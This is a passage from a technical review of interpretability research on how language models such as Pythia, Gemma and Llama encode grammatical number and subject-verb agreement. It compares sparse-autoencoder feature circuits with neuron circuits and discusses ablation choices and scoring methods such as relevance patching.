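The standard ranking finds almost nothing useful in five of the nine models, and all five have more than 90% of their variance along one direction. Llama-3.1-8B is also above 90% but scores 32%, perhaps because its huge values occur almost only at the first token. Correcting the ranking helps in all of the five except Pythia-6.9B, whose zeros come from a single SAE and remain unexplained. The correction made that SAE's top features far more reproducible but no better at changing the verb.

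This problem probably does little harm to the first feature circuits. Marks and colleagues trained their Pythia SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. In the example above, the sum is 10 for the first pair of features, 7.5 for the second, and 6 for a single feature that points along the dominant direction, so the penalty favours the single feature. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with such a penalty for eight models, and 95% to 100% of the most important features recurred between training runs. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, excluding the dominant direction hardly changes the reconstruction error. Patching between minimal pairs also gives some protection, because swapping a huge value that is the same in both sentences has no effect. Circuits that use other SAEs, or that rank features by the damage from setting them to zero, are much more vulnerable to this problem.

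### Choices that move a score

Ablating a node means replacing its activation with another value. Marks and colleagues use the node's mean activation at that token position, so that the fully ablated model has information about the task but none about the particular sentence. The scores therefore don't measure the contribution of information that the sentences share. The mean can also be a value that never occurs. For example, a feature that is 0 for singular subjects and 4 for plural ones has a mean of 2, which may affect later layers as a weak plural signal would.

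Kutsyk and colleagues compared mean ablation with setting nodes to zero. Setting the errors of four consecutive layers to zero lowered faithfulness more than mean-ablating them, but the choice made little difference for features. This suggests that much of the information in the errors is common to all the sentences. However, faithfulness was higher with zeros than with means when they ablated nearly all the errors and restored the top features, and it reached 1.0 with 100 features from each of layers 16 to 19. They had expected the opposite, since zeros should push the model further from its normal states. Neither method is reliably the stricter test, so faithfulness scores are comparable only between studies that ablate in the same way.

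The choice of replacement values can also change which features seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by the damage from replacing each feature's values with random draws from its usual values. Only 4% of the top 50 features recurred in another training run when the draws included zeros, compared with 83% when they replaced only nonzero values and drew only nonzero replacements.

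Marks and colleagues leave the early layers out of the scoring in both the first and published versions of their paper, because the nodes there mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences contain different ones. This is a fair reason not to expect the early nodes to generalise, but excluding them leaves the first step of the proposed mechanism untested. All the original activations reach layer 2 intact, including everything the model has already computed about the subject, so a circuit could score highly even if its early noun detectors were wrong. Using the same nouns in new sentences would test those nodes without requiring them to recognise new words.

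Marks and colleagues test the circuit on held-out pairs from the dataset used to find it, so that a circuit can't score well just by fitting the examples that produced it. But because the pairs follow fixed templates, the subject, the clause boundary and the distractor have the same positions in both sets. A circuit made of nodes at particular positions can't run on a sentence with an extra adjective unless someone realigns it. A circuit could therefore have high faithfulness on these pairs even if its mechanism works only for one sentence frame.

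Delisle and Tan chose features using one set of sentence templates and words, and tested them using another. Their success rates were 75% in Pythia-70M and 77% in Gemma-2-2B, the two models in which Marks and colleagues found their circuits. Because the test templates were new, these results are better evidence than any of the faithfulness scores that number features work across templates. However, they concern at most five features in one layer, and the rest of the model ran normally.

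## Pythia-70M examined again: plural marking and the routes to the verb

Marks and colleagues identified two routes in Pythia-70M by inspecting a graph whose edges were gradient estimates. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the same model with different SAEs and tested the links by swapping feature values between singular and plural sentences. They also found two routes from a distant subject to its verb. Nearly all the noun features that influence the verb had high values on plural nouns and low values on singular ones. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

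### Different SAEs in different places

The penalty in Marks and colleagues' SAEs keeps most features off, but it also shrinks the features that stay on. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty. Its encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(W_E(x - b)\right)$$

Training then only has to minimise the squared reconstruction error. As *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out, researchers can also set the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting the penalty's λ until the number comes out right. Solinsky and Pakhomov set k to 32.

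They also trained Matryoshka SAEs, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines by a series of nested feature sets, for example the first 500 features, the first 2,000 and all 8,192. During training, each set has to reconstruct the activation without the features after it. The early features therefore tend to be broad and the later ones more specific. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this design doesn't guarantee the same useful features in a second training run.

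Solinsky and Pakhomov placed SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP layer in Pythia-70M, which makes 12 places. They added Matryoshka SAEs for the embeddings, for the inside of each attention head, and for the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each word. They left out the residual stream because it mixes the outputs of all earlier layers. This avoids the residual stream errors that Marks and colleagues' circuits depended on, but information that builds up over several layers will never show up as a single feature. (Anyone repeating the work should check the code for the size of the TopK SAEs, which the paper gives as 32,768 features in one place and 16,384 in another.)

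The SAEs explained 80% to 90% of the variance at nearly every location, but SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia with random weights explained about as much. High explained variance therefore shows that the activations have some regular structure, which can come from the text alone, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningful.

The paper names features by layer (counting from zero), component and number, so 0:mlp:134 is feature 134 in the first MLP layer. The prefix "we" stands for the embeddings and "wu" for the unembedding matrix. A feature's value can be negative because it is the dot product of the layer's output with the feature's direction, and not the encoder's output. Changing a feature moves the layer's output along that direction and leaves everything else unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

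### Why 367 verb pairs

Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that using a single pair of verbs confounds number with the verbs' other functions. "Is" and "are" also form the progressive ("is walking"), and "has" and "have" form the perfect. A feature that matters for such a pair may have more to do with tense than with the subject. Newman and colleagues had raised a related concern about hand-picked verbs.

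They therefore collected every verb they could measure in one step. Both forms had to be single lowercase tokens, which ruled out "uphold", because Pythia splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds". They also dropped words that are often used as nouns, such as "houses". This left 367 pairs.

For each pair, the basic measure is the log probability difference G. They add up the pairs to get an overall preference for singular verbs, B, giving each pair the weight

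$$w = \frac{-1}{\ln\left(p_{\text{singular}} + p_{\text{plural}}\right)}$$

A pair with a combined probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and a pair with 0.0001 gets 0.11, so the first pair is a thousand times as probable but counts only about four times as much. Without the weights, noise from rare verbs would dominate the score. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" only 0.00005.

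B also penalizes interventions that change how likely the model is to produce a given verb in either form, or any of the tested verbs, which makes it harder for an intervention to score well by damaging the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov chose the formula by trial and error with different interventions, so B's exact values are somewhat arbitrary, but it is still a much broader test than comparing "is" with "are".

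### What a feature can do and what the model uses it for

Their early searches used plain gradients, whereas Marks and colleagues average the gradient along a path. In one test, they looked for interventions that would flip the verb among the 60 with the strongest estimated effects. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, they found three plural-noun features in the first MLP layer (47, 134 and 829). On sentences where the verb belongs inside the relative clause, they found only 134. But features 47 and 829 both had a strong effect in those sentences when changed by a realistic amount.

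The problem was worse in the larger models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the gradient search missed important embedding features. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore tested every embedding feature by swapping them one at a time, 16,384 in one model and 32,768 in the other. The same test on Pythia's embeddings found nothing new. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that gradients shrink as they propagate back to the early layers. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' finding that first-order estimates were too low early in Pythia, and it supports Marks and colleagues' choice of integrated gradients.

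Feature 4:mlp:961 posed a different problem. When the experimenters added it at the last token of sentences like "The man that the dog sees", it strongly and consistently promoted plural forms across many verbs and sentences. By every test they had at that point, it looked like part of the mechanism.

They then found that, without intervention, the feature's value in these sentences varied with whether "dog", the noun inside the clause, was singular or plural. The upcoming verb has to agree with "man", so the model can't be using 4:mlp:961 to find the right form. If the feature's ordinary values affect the verb here at all, they favour the form that agrees with "dog".

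Swapping values within a minimal pair would avoid this mistake, because 4:mlp:961 hardly changes when only "man" becomes "men". The mistake can arise when the experimenter chooses the strength at which to add a feature, as in one of Solinsky and Pakhomov's illustrations, which adds 4:mlp:961 at a strength of 50. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, changed the grammar of Llama's translations by setting a feature to a multiple of its highest observed value, and chose the multiple that worked best. Such experiments show that a feature can control the output, which is useful for steering a model, but they don't show that the feature normally does so.

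Pythia also has features that reliably distinguish plural nouns from singular ones, but changing them has no effect on the verb. Like a successful probe, such a feature shows only that information about number is present in the model.

### Screening, swapping and the strength of an edge

The final procedure combines a check on ordinary values with real interventions:

1. Record each feature's values on singular and plural versions of the sentences, and keep the feature if the two sets of values hardly overlap.
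2. Use gradients to shortlist up to 200 features per position in each part of the model, the 100 most positive and the 100 most negative.
3. Swap each remaining feature between the two members of a pair, and keep it if this moves B far enough.
4. Test every link between the features that are left in the same way.
5. Remove a direct link if it becomes too weak once the features in between are held at their normal values.

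The measure of overlap in step 1 is Cliff's delta. It compares every plural value with every singular value:

$$\delta = P(\text{plural value is higher}) - P(\text{plural value is lower})$$

Suppose a feature has the values 4, 5 and 6 on three plural sentences and 0, 1 and 5 on three singular ones. Of the nine comparisons, the plural value is higher in seven and lower in one, with one tie. Delta is (7 − 1)/9, or 0.67, which is just below the cutoff of 0.7, so the feature fails. Features with a delta near −1, which are higher on singular subjects, also pass. Feature 4:mlp:961 fails this test on sentences where only the main subject differs.

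Steps 3 and 4 use a quantity called strength. Let s and p be the singular and plural sentences of a pair, c the feature that the experimenter changes, and e the later feature that it might affect. The strength towards the singular is

$$\text{strength}_s(c \to e) = \frac{e\big(p \mid \text{do}(c = c(s))\big) - e(p)}{e(s) - e(p)}$$

The denominator is the full difference in e between the two sentences. The numerator is how much of that difference appears when only c is set to its singular value. The strength towards the plural is calculated by starting from the singular sentence and setting c to its plural value. Replacing e with B measures the effect on the verb and gives the formula the same form as Yao and colleagues' sufficiency.

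Solinsky and Pakhomov report an average strength of 0.75, across a relative clause, for the link from 0:mlp:134 at the subject to 5:attn:966 at the last token, a feature that promotes plural verbs. As an example with invented values, 5:attn:966 might be 4 in a plural sentence and 0 in the singular one, and fall from 4 to 1 when 0:mlp:134 is set to its value from the singular sentence. The strength would then be (1 − 4)/(0 − 4) = 0.75.

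The diagrams include any feature or link with a strength above 0.2 in at least one direction. The only reason for the cutoff is to keep them readable. Because the test changes one feature at a time, it can miss features that duplicate each other. The strengths also don't add up to a score for the whole circuit, so they can't replace faithfulness.

### Two routes to the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov used all but the simplest of the four constructions from Marks and colleagues. They also made 200 pairs with long relative clauses, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

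When the verb belongs inside the relative clause, as in "The man that the dogs", its subject is the last token, so the model doesn't need to attend to earlier positions. Solinsky and Pakhomov call this a 0-hop circuit. Plural-noun features at "dogs" feed into verb features at the same position. Some of those verb features also work in the other constructions, but some in MLP layer 4 appear only in this one.

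When other words separate the subject and verb, the plural information takes two routes at once. On the direct (1-hop) route, attention carries it from the subject to the last token. One head in layer 5 accounts for 56% of the effect of 0:mlp:134 on 5:attn:966.

The relay (2-hop) route passes through the token immediately after the subject, such as "that" or "in". At this token, the layer 2 attention feature 2:attn:1119 is high after a singular subject, and 2:attn:4007 is high after a plural one. The first inhibits and the second promotes 4:attn:429, a feature at the last token that makes plural verbs more likely.

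The part of this route that runs through 2:attn:1119 is a double negative. Plural nouns inhibit a feature that itself inhibits plural verbs:

| | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plural-noun features at the subject | low | high |
| 2:attn:1119 on the relay route | high | low |
| 4:attn:429 at the last token | low | high |
| Effect on plural verbs | suppressed | released |

When the subject is singular, nothing lowers the activation of 2:attn:1119, so plural verbs stay suppressed. Solinsky and Pakhomov found this sequence in the prepositional sentences and in both the short and long relative clauses.

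Even in the long sentences, they found important features only at the subject, the token after it and the last token. They found no relays elsewhere and no routes with three or more hops. This fits Marks and colleagues' circuit, which had many nodes at "that", the token after the subject, and confirms that features there carry the subject's number.

All the circuits end by suppressing wu:3016, a feature of the unembedding matrix that favours singular verbs such as "is", "includes" and "teaches". This is the most important step in every set of sentences. The model seems to produce this feature by default, and a plural subject weakens it. A matching feature for plural verbs, wu:2871, plays a smaller part. It is not known what produces wu:3016, and finding out would require comparing prompts that call for a verb with prompts that don't.

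The relay route also helps explain agreement attraction. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother". But after a plural main subject, the model copies 4:attn:429 onto all the later tokens of the clause, including the one where it has to choose a singular verb. Removing the feature from the last token made the model prefer singular verbs more strongly. Lakretz and colleagues had only suspected such interference in the LSTM. The result also fits Pythia's errors, since a plural main subject disrupts a singular verb inside the clause more than a singular main subject disrupts a plural one.

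The circuits don't show how attention picks out the subject. A head attends from one token to another when the later token's query vector matches the earlier token's key vector, so Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a feature meaning "subject of the verb" in both. They took the layer-5 head from the direct route and removed each of its 1,024 query features in turn. In 11.0% of cases, the link from plural noun to plural verb lost more than half its strength. Removing random directions had the same effect in 11.6% of cases, so these SAE features were no better than chance. The SAEs for the head's value vectors, which carry what it copies, did better. Across relative clauses, one value feature accounted for more than half the effect in about 54% of links.

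### Plural marked, singular by default

Linguists call the English plural the marked form. Theories that disagree about much else treat it as a singular word plus an abstract feature of plurality, according to *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (2022). In a privative system, plural nouns carry a mark and singular nouns carry none, whereas in a binary system singular and plural nouns each carry their own.

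Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that all three models are mostly privative. Their main evidence comes from the embeddings, where each token has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the sentence. The table gives the feature with the strongest effect on the verb in each model:

| Model and construction | Strongest feature | Strength towards singular | Strength towards plural | Features above the cutoff |
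|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, across a phrase | we:97 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Pythia-70M, across a clause | we:97 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 8 |
| Pythia-70M, within a clause | we:97 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, across a phrase | we:533 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, across a clause | we:533 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, within a clause | we:533 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, across a phrase | we:440 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
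| Llama-3.1-8B, across a clause | we:440 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, within a clause | we:440 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3 |

Fifteen different features passed the cutoff across the three models, and 14 of them activate strongly on plural nouns. The other, we:5548 in Llama, activates strongly on singular nouns and mattered only within a relative clause, with a strength of 0.32 in both directions. Most of the 14 have indices below 2,000, which suggests they are fairly broad features in a Matryoshka SAE, while we:5548 has a much higher index.

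The long sentences are a further exception, because only in that set did Pythia's circuit contain noun features that activate strongly on singular subjects. That circuit was too complicated for Solinsky and Pakhomov to draw, so it is hard to tell how much those features matter. Still, the result is cleanest in short templates.

In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature from a plural noun also has a much larger effect than adding it to a singular one. Across a relative clause, the strengths of Pythia's eight features sum to 3.6 towards the singular and 0.79 towards the plural. The features can't each be contributing separately, because a sum of 3.6 would then mean that together they remove the whole preference more than three times over.

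This looks like the AND gates that Chen and colleagues describe. If a plural verb needs most of the plural signal, removing any large part of that signal is enough to bring back the singular verb, while adding one part to a singular noun has little effect. That would fit a singular default. Llama's main feature, we:440, behaves more like an OR gate. Adding it is often enough to produce a plural verb, and other signals partly make up for its removal. All three models therefore show evidence of plural marking, but Llama doesn't show evidence that plural verbs need more support than singular ones.

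Pythia's eight features are probably not eight separate signals either. Some have distinct themes. Feature we:108 is highest on people ("children", "voters"), we:1173 on objects ("lamps", "buckets") and we:365 on art, learning and religion ("poems", "churches"). But we:1173 also has a strength of about 0.5 in sentences whose subjects include lawyers and boys, probably because the directions overlap, so moving a noun along one changes its value on the others. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect their SAEs split some features that should have been one, such as 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829, which have almost the same links.

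The larger models have fewer features for grammatical number, and one of them dominates. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a hopeful sign that the method will scale. But there are only three models, and their SAEs differ in size, so the pattern may only reflect differences between the SAEs.

### Could the SAEs have produced this result?

A standard SAE can add a feature's direction to its reconstruction but can't subtract it. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this distorts any contrast with two opposite sides, such as male and female. The SAE has to learn a separate feature for each side or lose one. If it learned both singular and plural, Solinsky and Pakhomov's search should have found both, but if it lost the singular, the model would look privative even if it wasn't.

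The SAE might lack a feature for the singular because singular nouns are more common, which puts the average closer to them. Suppose that singular nouns have the value −1 along some direction and plural nouns have +1, and that three quarters of nouns are singular. The average is −0.5, which the SAE's bias can supply without using a feature. Singular nouns are then only 0.5 away from the bias, while plural nouns are 1.5 away. If the SAE ignores the distinction, the squared error is nine times as large on a plural noun as on a singular one. With only 32 features per token, the SAE might well use one for the plural and none for the singular, although the model represents them as equal and opposite.

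Reading features as dot products makes this harder to rule out. A direction that gives high values for plural nouns gives low values for singular ones, and Solinsky and Pakhomov often saw negative values. They trust the result partly because the SAE doesn't allow negative activations, so training should avoid features that would need them. But which end of the direction counts as "on" may depend on the SAE. A better test is to compare nouns with other words, which should have about the same value as singular nouns in a privative model and fall between singular and plural nouns in a binary one.

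Some evidence suggests that the SAEs aren't the cause. The same kinds of SAE learned features elsewhere in Pythia that take high values for singular subjects, including 2:attn:1119 and wu:3016, so they can represent the singular in general. Brinkmann and colleagues also found sets of features for singular number in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. However, they chose those features by their effect on a probe, and they noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe have little effect on the model's output.

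If Pythia encodes grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs, as Lasri and colleagues found in BERT, the encoding could be privative for nouns and binary for verbs. The features roughly suggest this pattern.

Evidence that doesn't rely on SAEs is more convincing. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found neurons that detect plural subjects and respond to singular subjects much as they do to words that aren't nouns, as expected of a privative model.

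In an earlier study, *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) examined the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found their number units. They divided the network's predictions into a part that comes from the words and a part that comes from its fixed bias terms. On sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", the network, using only the contribution of the biases in its gates, chose the right verb for at least 98.8% of singular subjects and at most 7% of plural ones. It therefore defaulted to singular verbs and needed evidence from the subject to choose a plural one.

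That network also had a unit, Lakretz and colleagues' unit 988, that mattered only for singular subjects. A model can therefore have both a singular default and a dedicated singular signal, so finding a default, as with wu:3016, doesn't establish that nouns carry no singular mark.

It is also unclear where the default comes from. Solinsky and Pakhomov think it reflects the language in the training data, and they point out that people also process plurals differently from singulars. At least in the LSTM, the default can't simply be the more common verb form, because Jumelet and colleagues found that the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as frequent as the singular ones in its training text. Studies of early training also disagree. The Pythia models that Yao and colleagues followed at first always preferred singular verbs, while the models in *Language acquisition* (2023)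 began with a bias towards plural ones.

The AbsTopK SAE introduced by Zhu and colleagues could test the SAE explanation directly. It keeps the k features with the largest absolute values, so a single feature can be positive on "man" and negative on "woman". Zhu and colleagues trained such SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, among other models, but didn't test them on agreement. A number feature that was strongly positive on plural nouns, strongly negative on singular ones and near zero on everything else would be strong evidence against the privative account. If the feature stayed near zero on singular nouns too, Solinsky and Pakhomov's reading would be much better supported.

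## Neurons against learned features in Llama 3.1 8B

Solinsky and Pakhomov couldn't rule out that their SAEs had produced the pattern they saw in Pythia-70M. Circuits made of a model's own neurons would avoid that doubt, but Marks and colleagues needed at least 15 times as many neurons as features in Pythia-70M, and 100 times as many in Gemma-2-2B. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to which numbers inside the model researchers count as neurons and how they score them. After changing both, they found neuron circuits for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, that are about as small as circuits made of SAE features.

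### Which numbers count as neurons

In each layer of Llama, the MLP computes

$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

The input x is the 4,096-entry vector at one token position. Two matrices each map x to 14,336 numbers. SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, transforms each number in the first set, and ⊙ multiplies the results by the second set entry by entry. The products, h, are the activations of the MLP neurons. The last matrix maps h to a 4,096-entry output y, which the model adds to the residual stream.

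Marks and colleagues used the entries of output vectors such as y as neurons. Arora and colleagues use the entries of h, which they have better reason to treat as units. The entries of y have no special status, because we could rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust all the matrices that read from it or write to it without changing the model's predictions. Each entry of y would then be a different mixture of the original entries.

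Applying the same rotation to h changes what the layer computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. With ReLU, for example, (2, −2) becomes (2, 0). Rotating (2, −2) by 45 degrees first gives (2.83, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −2) instead of (2, 0). Researchers call axes like those of h a privileged basis. Such a basis makes training more likely to align useful distinctions with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

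The choice also affects the size of a circuit. Each neuron writes a fixed direction across all 4,096 entries of y. If a neuron's effect on the verb preference were spread evenly across those entries, a circuit would need half of them to recover half the effect. Real directions are less even, but with integrated gradients as the scoring method, Arora and colleagues still found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries with similar scores. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread through the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output entries were concentrated in the last two.

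### Relevance patching

Under integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues therefore switched to relevance patching, which they had developed at the same time as the team behind *RelP*. The method runs the model normally on the original sentence, then computes gradients as if every nonlinear step were multiplication by a constant taken from that run. A neuron's score is

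$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial\, m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x}$$

Here x is the original sentence, x′ is the same sentence with the subject's number changed, and m is the preference for the verb that agrees with the subject of x. One backward pass gives every neuron's score.

Normalisation shows why freezing helps. Before each block, Llama divides a vector by its root mean square, r. (It also applies fixed scales, which don't matter here.) For the vector (1, 7), r is 5 and the result is (0.2, 1.4). Suppose that patching replaces the 7 with another value:

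| The 7 becomes | True change in the second output | Estimate from the ordinary gradient | Estimate with r frozen at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −2.8 | −0.056 | −2.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.024 | −1.2 |

The ordinary gradient is only 0.004, because the second entry dominates the vector and raising it raises r almost as fast. Freezing r gives a gradient of 1/5. That estimate is exactly right in the first row, where r doesn't change, and three times too large in the second, where r falls to 1. The ordinary gradient misses nearly all the effect in both rows.

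The other rules follow the same idea. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and the method freezes that number. An attention head averages vectors from earlier positions, and the method freezes the weights of the average. For the product inside the MLP, the method instead halves the gradients, because the product would otherwise be counted twice. If the two factors are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, twice the actual product of 6.

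These rules affect only which neurons enter the circuit. Arora and colleagues test the circuit by ablation in the unmodified model, so a poor estimate can lead to the wrong neurons being included but can't inflate the circuit's faithfulness.

*RelP* compares the scores with real activation patching on 100 sentence pairs from another task, predicting which of two people receives something. For MLP outputs in Pythia-70M, the correlation with activation patching was 0.51 for the first-order estimate and 0.97 for relevance patching. Relevance patching was less accurate in Qwen2-7B, the tested model closest in size to Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62.

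In the same paper's agreement experiment on Pythia-70M, relevance patching improved the neuron circuits and the feature circuits without the attention and MLP error nodes. But recovering half of the performance still took about 1,500 neurons. These neurons were output entries, as in Marks and colleagues' work, which suggests that the choice of unit matters more than the scoring method. The two versions of the method also differ, because Arora and colleagues used the rule that freezes attention weights, while *RelP* lists it but didn't use it in its experiments.

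Relevance patching isn't better for every kind of component. Arora and colleagues also tested it on whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, using five tasks from a public benchmark. Its average error was 0.08, the same as the first-order estimate's, while the best variant of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

### About 200 neurons

For agreement, Arora and colleagues used the four constructions from Marks and colleagues. For each construction, they used 300 sentence pairs to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. They compared the neurons with features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and each has eight times as many features as its input vectors have entries. They treated each SAE error as a single node and included it in a circuit if its score was high enough.

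With relevance patching, circuits of about 200 neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, averaged over the four constructions. A five-token prompt has about 2.3 million neuron nodes, so these circuits keep roughly one in 11,000. Relevance patching slightly improved the circuits made of SAE features from MLP outputs but not those made of features from the residual stream. It improved the neuron circuits more, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

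The node counts, if anything, favor the SAEs, because each SAE reconstruction error counts as only one node. The fairest comparison is between neurons and MLP output features, because both describe what the MLP layers compute. Residual stream features must also represent what attention contributes. With only 40 test pairs per construction, small differences between the curves don't mean much.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and in Gemma-2-9B, with only the smaller size. Neuron circuits were again much smaller than circuits of output entries, about 100 times smaller in the 2B model. They came close to the SAE circuits but did not clearly match them, and wider SAEs made little difference. Marks and colleagues had needed 50,000 neurons for Gemma-2-2B. A hundredfold reduction would bring that down to 500, about the number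 of features they needed, although their neurons also included entries from attention and the residual stream.

Another experiment selected neurons without minimal pairs. Each neuron's score was its activation times its frozen gradient, as if the comparison value were zero. Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and the circuits found with relevance patching again had fewer neurons than those found with integrated gradients. The method can therefore be used where nobody can write a matching sentence. But the sentences still came from the templates, and the researchers had to specify the right and wrong verb.

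The connections between neurons were far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. A person could look through 200 neurons, but not that many connections. The best results came from counting only direct effects between neurons, with the MLP layers in between held constant, much as Marks and colleagues do for features.

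### What the neurons respond to

For agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), Arora and colleagues examined a larger circuit of 500 nodes. At "secretaries" and "near", the top neurons are mostly in the middle layers and encode the number of the noun. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the strongest are in the last few layers and concern the form of the verb. Three examples, with layers counted from zero:

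| Neuron | Positions | What the researchers saw in its top examples | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4140 in layer 17 | secretaries, near | Plural nouns in several languages | Words for qualities or categories |
| 12056 in layer 19 | secretaries, near, cars | Plural subjects in English | Direct references to objects or concepts |
| 11158 in layer 30 | cars | The English pronoun "it" | "It" and "may" |

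The same neurons appear at the subject and at the word after it, "near". Their effect at "near" can reach the verb only through attention. This fits what Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M, where information about the subject passes through the next token to the verb.

The automatic descriptions are much less useful than the examples. The description "words for qualities or categories" doesn't indicate that the neuron detects plurals. One possible reason is that another team wrote them for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, while the agreement circuits come from the base model. Llama's neurons can also take negative values, and a neuron may respond to one thing with positive values and another with negative values. Neuron 12056 is negative on English plural subjects but positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "can".

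### Small circuits and readable ones

Raters in Marks and colleagues' study found features much easier to interpret than neurons, but the agreement neurons they rated presumably came from circuits of output entries. No one has run the same test on the hidden neurons of an agreement circuit, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed.

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into sensible groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of most groups altered the answer as expected. This shows that some neurons are readable, but it provides little evidence about the other 234.

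Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked a language model to group the components of Gemma-2-2B by concept on 100 questions about capitals. It grouped 60.2% of learned features but only 21.6% of neurons. The features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron graphs had about 148 nodes and the feature graphs 45, so the neuron graphs included lower-ranked nodes. The model grouped a similar number of nodes in each, averaging 32 neurons and 27 features. Still, the neuron graphs sometimes lacked a concept that the feature graphs had, such as Vermont in a question about Burlington.

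*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests why both sides can find support. In an automated test on Gemma 3 4B, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly. The neurons did noticeably worse when judged over their full range of activity, because weaker activations often have unrelated causes, so a researcher who reads only the top examples will overestimate how interpretable a neuron is.

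They also found that many transcoder features in late layers are nearly copies of single neurons. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these copies made up roughly half of feature activity in late layers, but much less in early ones. If this holds for agreement, the late units that favour one verb form may be much the same in both kinds of circuit, and learned features may add more to the early detection of particular nouns. A feature copied from a neuron was active about a third as often as the neuron, so it may still be the cleaner unit.

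Short text samples also make neurons harder to label. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a neuron's activation in Llama came from nearby words. After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens explained less and less of it. A neuron that is active at "cars" because of a subject several words earlier could easily look like a neuron for "cars".

### Attention and the templates

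The neuron circuits leave out attention heads, the only components that can carry the subject's number to the verb. Only MLP neurons are ablated, so the heads keep running. Africa's study of GPT-2 did the reverse, testing attention heads while every MLP layer kept running. The faithfulness formula also subtracts any preference that remains when all the neurons are set to their means. The near-perfect scores therefore apply only to the part of agreement that depends on MLP neurons, and don't show how large that part is. Measuring its size would require a circuit that includes both neurons and heads, with everything else ablated.

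They also don't show how the model finds the subject. A neuron could help by making a head attend to "secretaries" rather than "cars", but such a neuron may have the same value for singular and plural subjects, so minimal pairs can't detect it. The experiment without pairs might have found it, but relevance patching freezes the attention weights and so leaves out a neuron's effect on them. Ablation might not reveal the omission either. Within each construction, the noun that the verb agrees with is always at the same position, so a neuron's average activation at each position could be enough to keep the heads attending to that noun.

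It is unclear whether the templates favour neurons or features. They use a limited set of nouns, and a wider vocabulary might require many specialised features, each with a small average score, which would enlarge the SAE circuits. But ordinary text would also contain more of the unrelated patterns that activate each neuron, and features are better at picking out specific expressions. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself for 75.6% of them, compared with almost none for the best-matching neuron.

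## Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1B, traced through training

Yao and colleagues include the attention step that the neuron circuits in Llama leave out. In Pythia-1B, they trace a path from subject to verb through 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. They also measure how the components behind agreement changed during training in this model and ten smaller ones.

### Necessity and sufficiency

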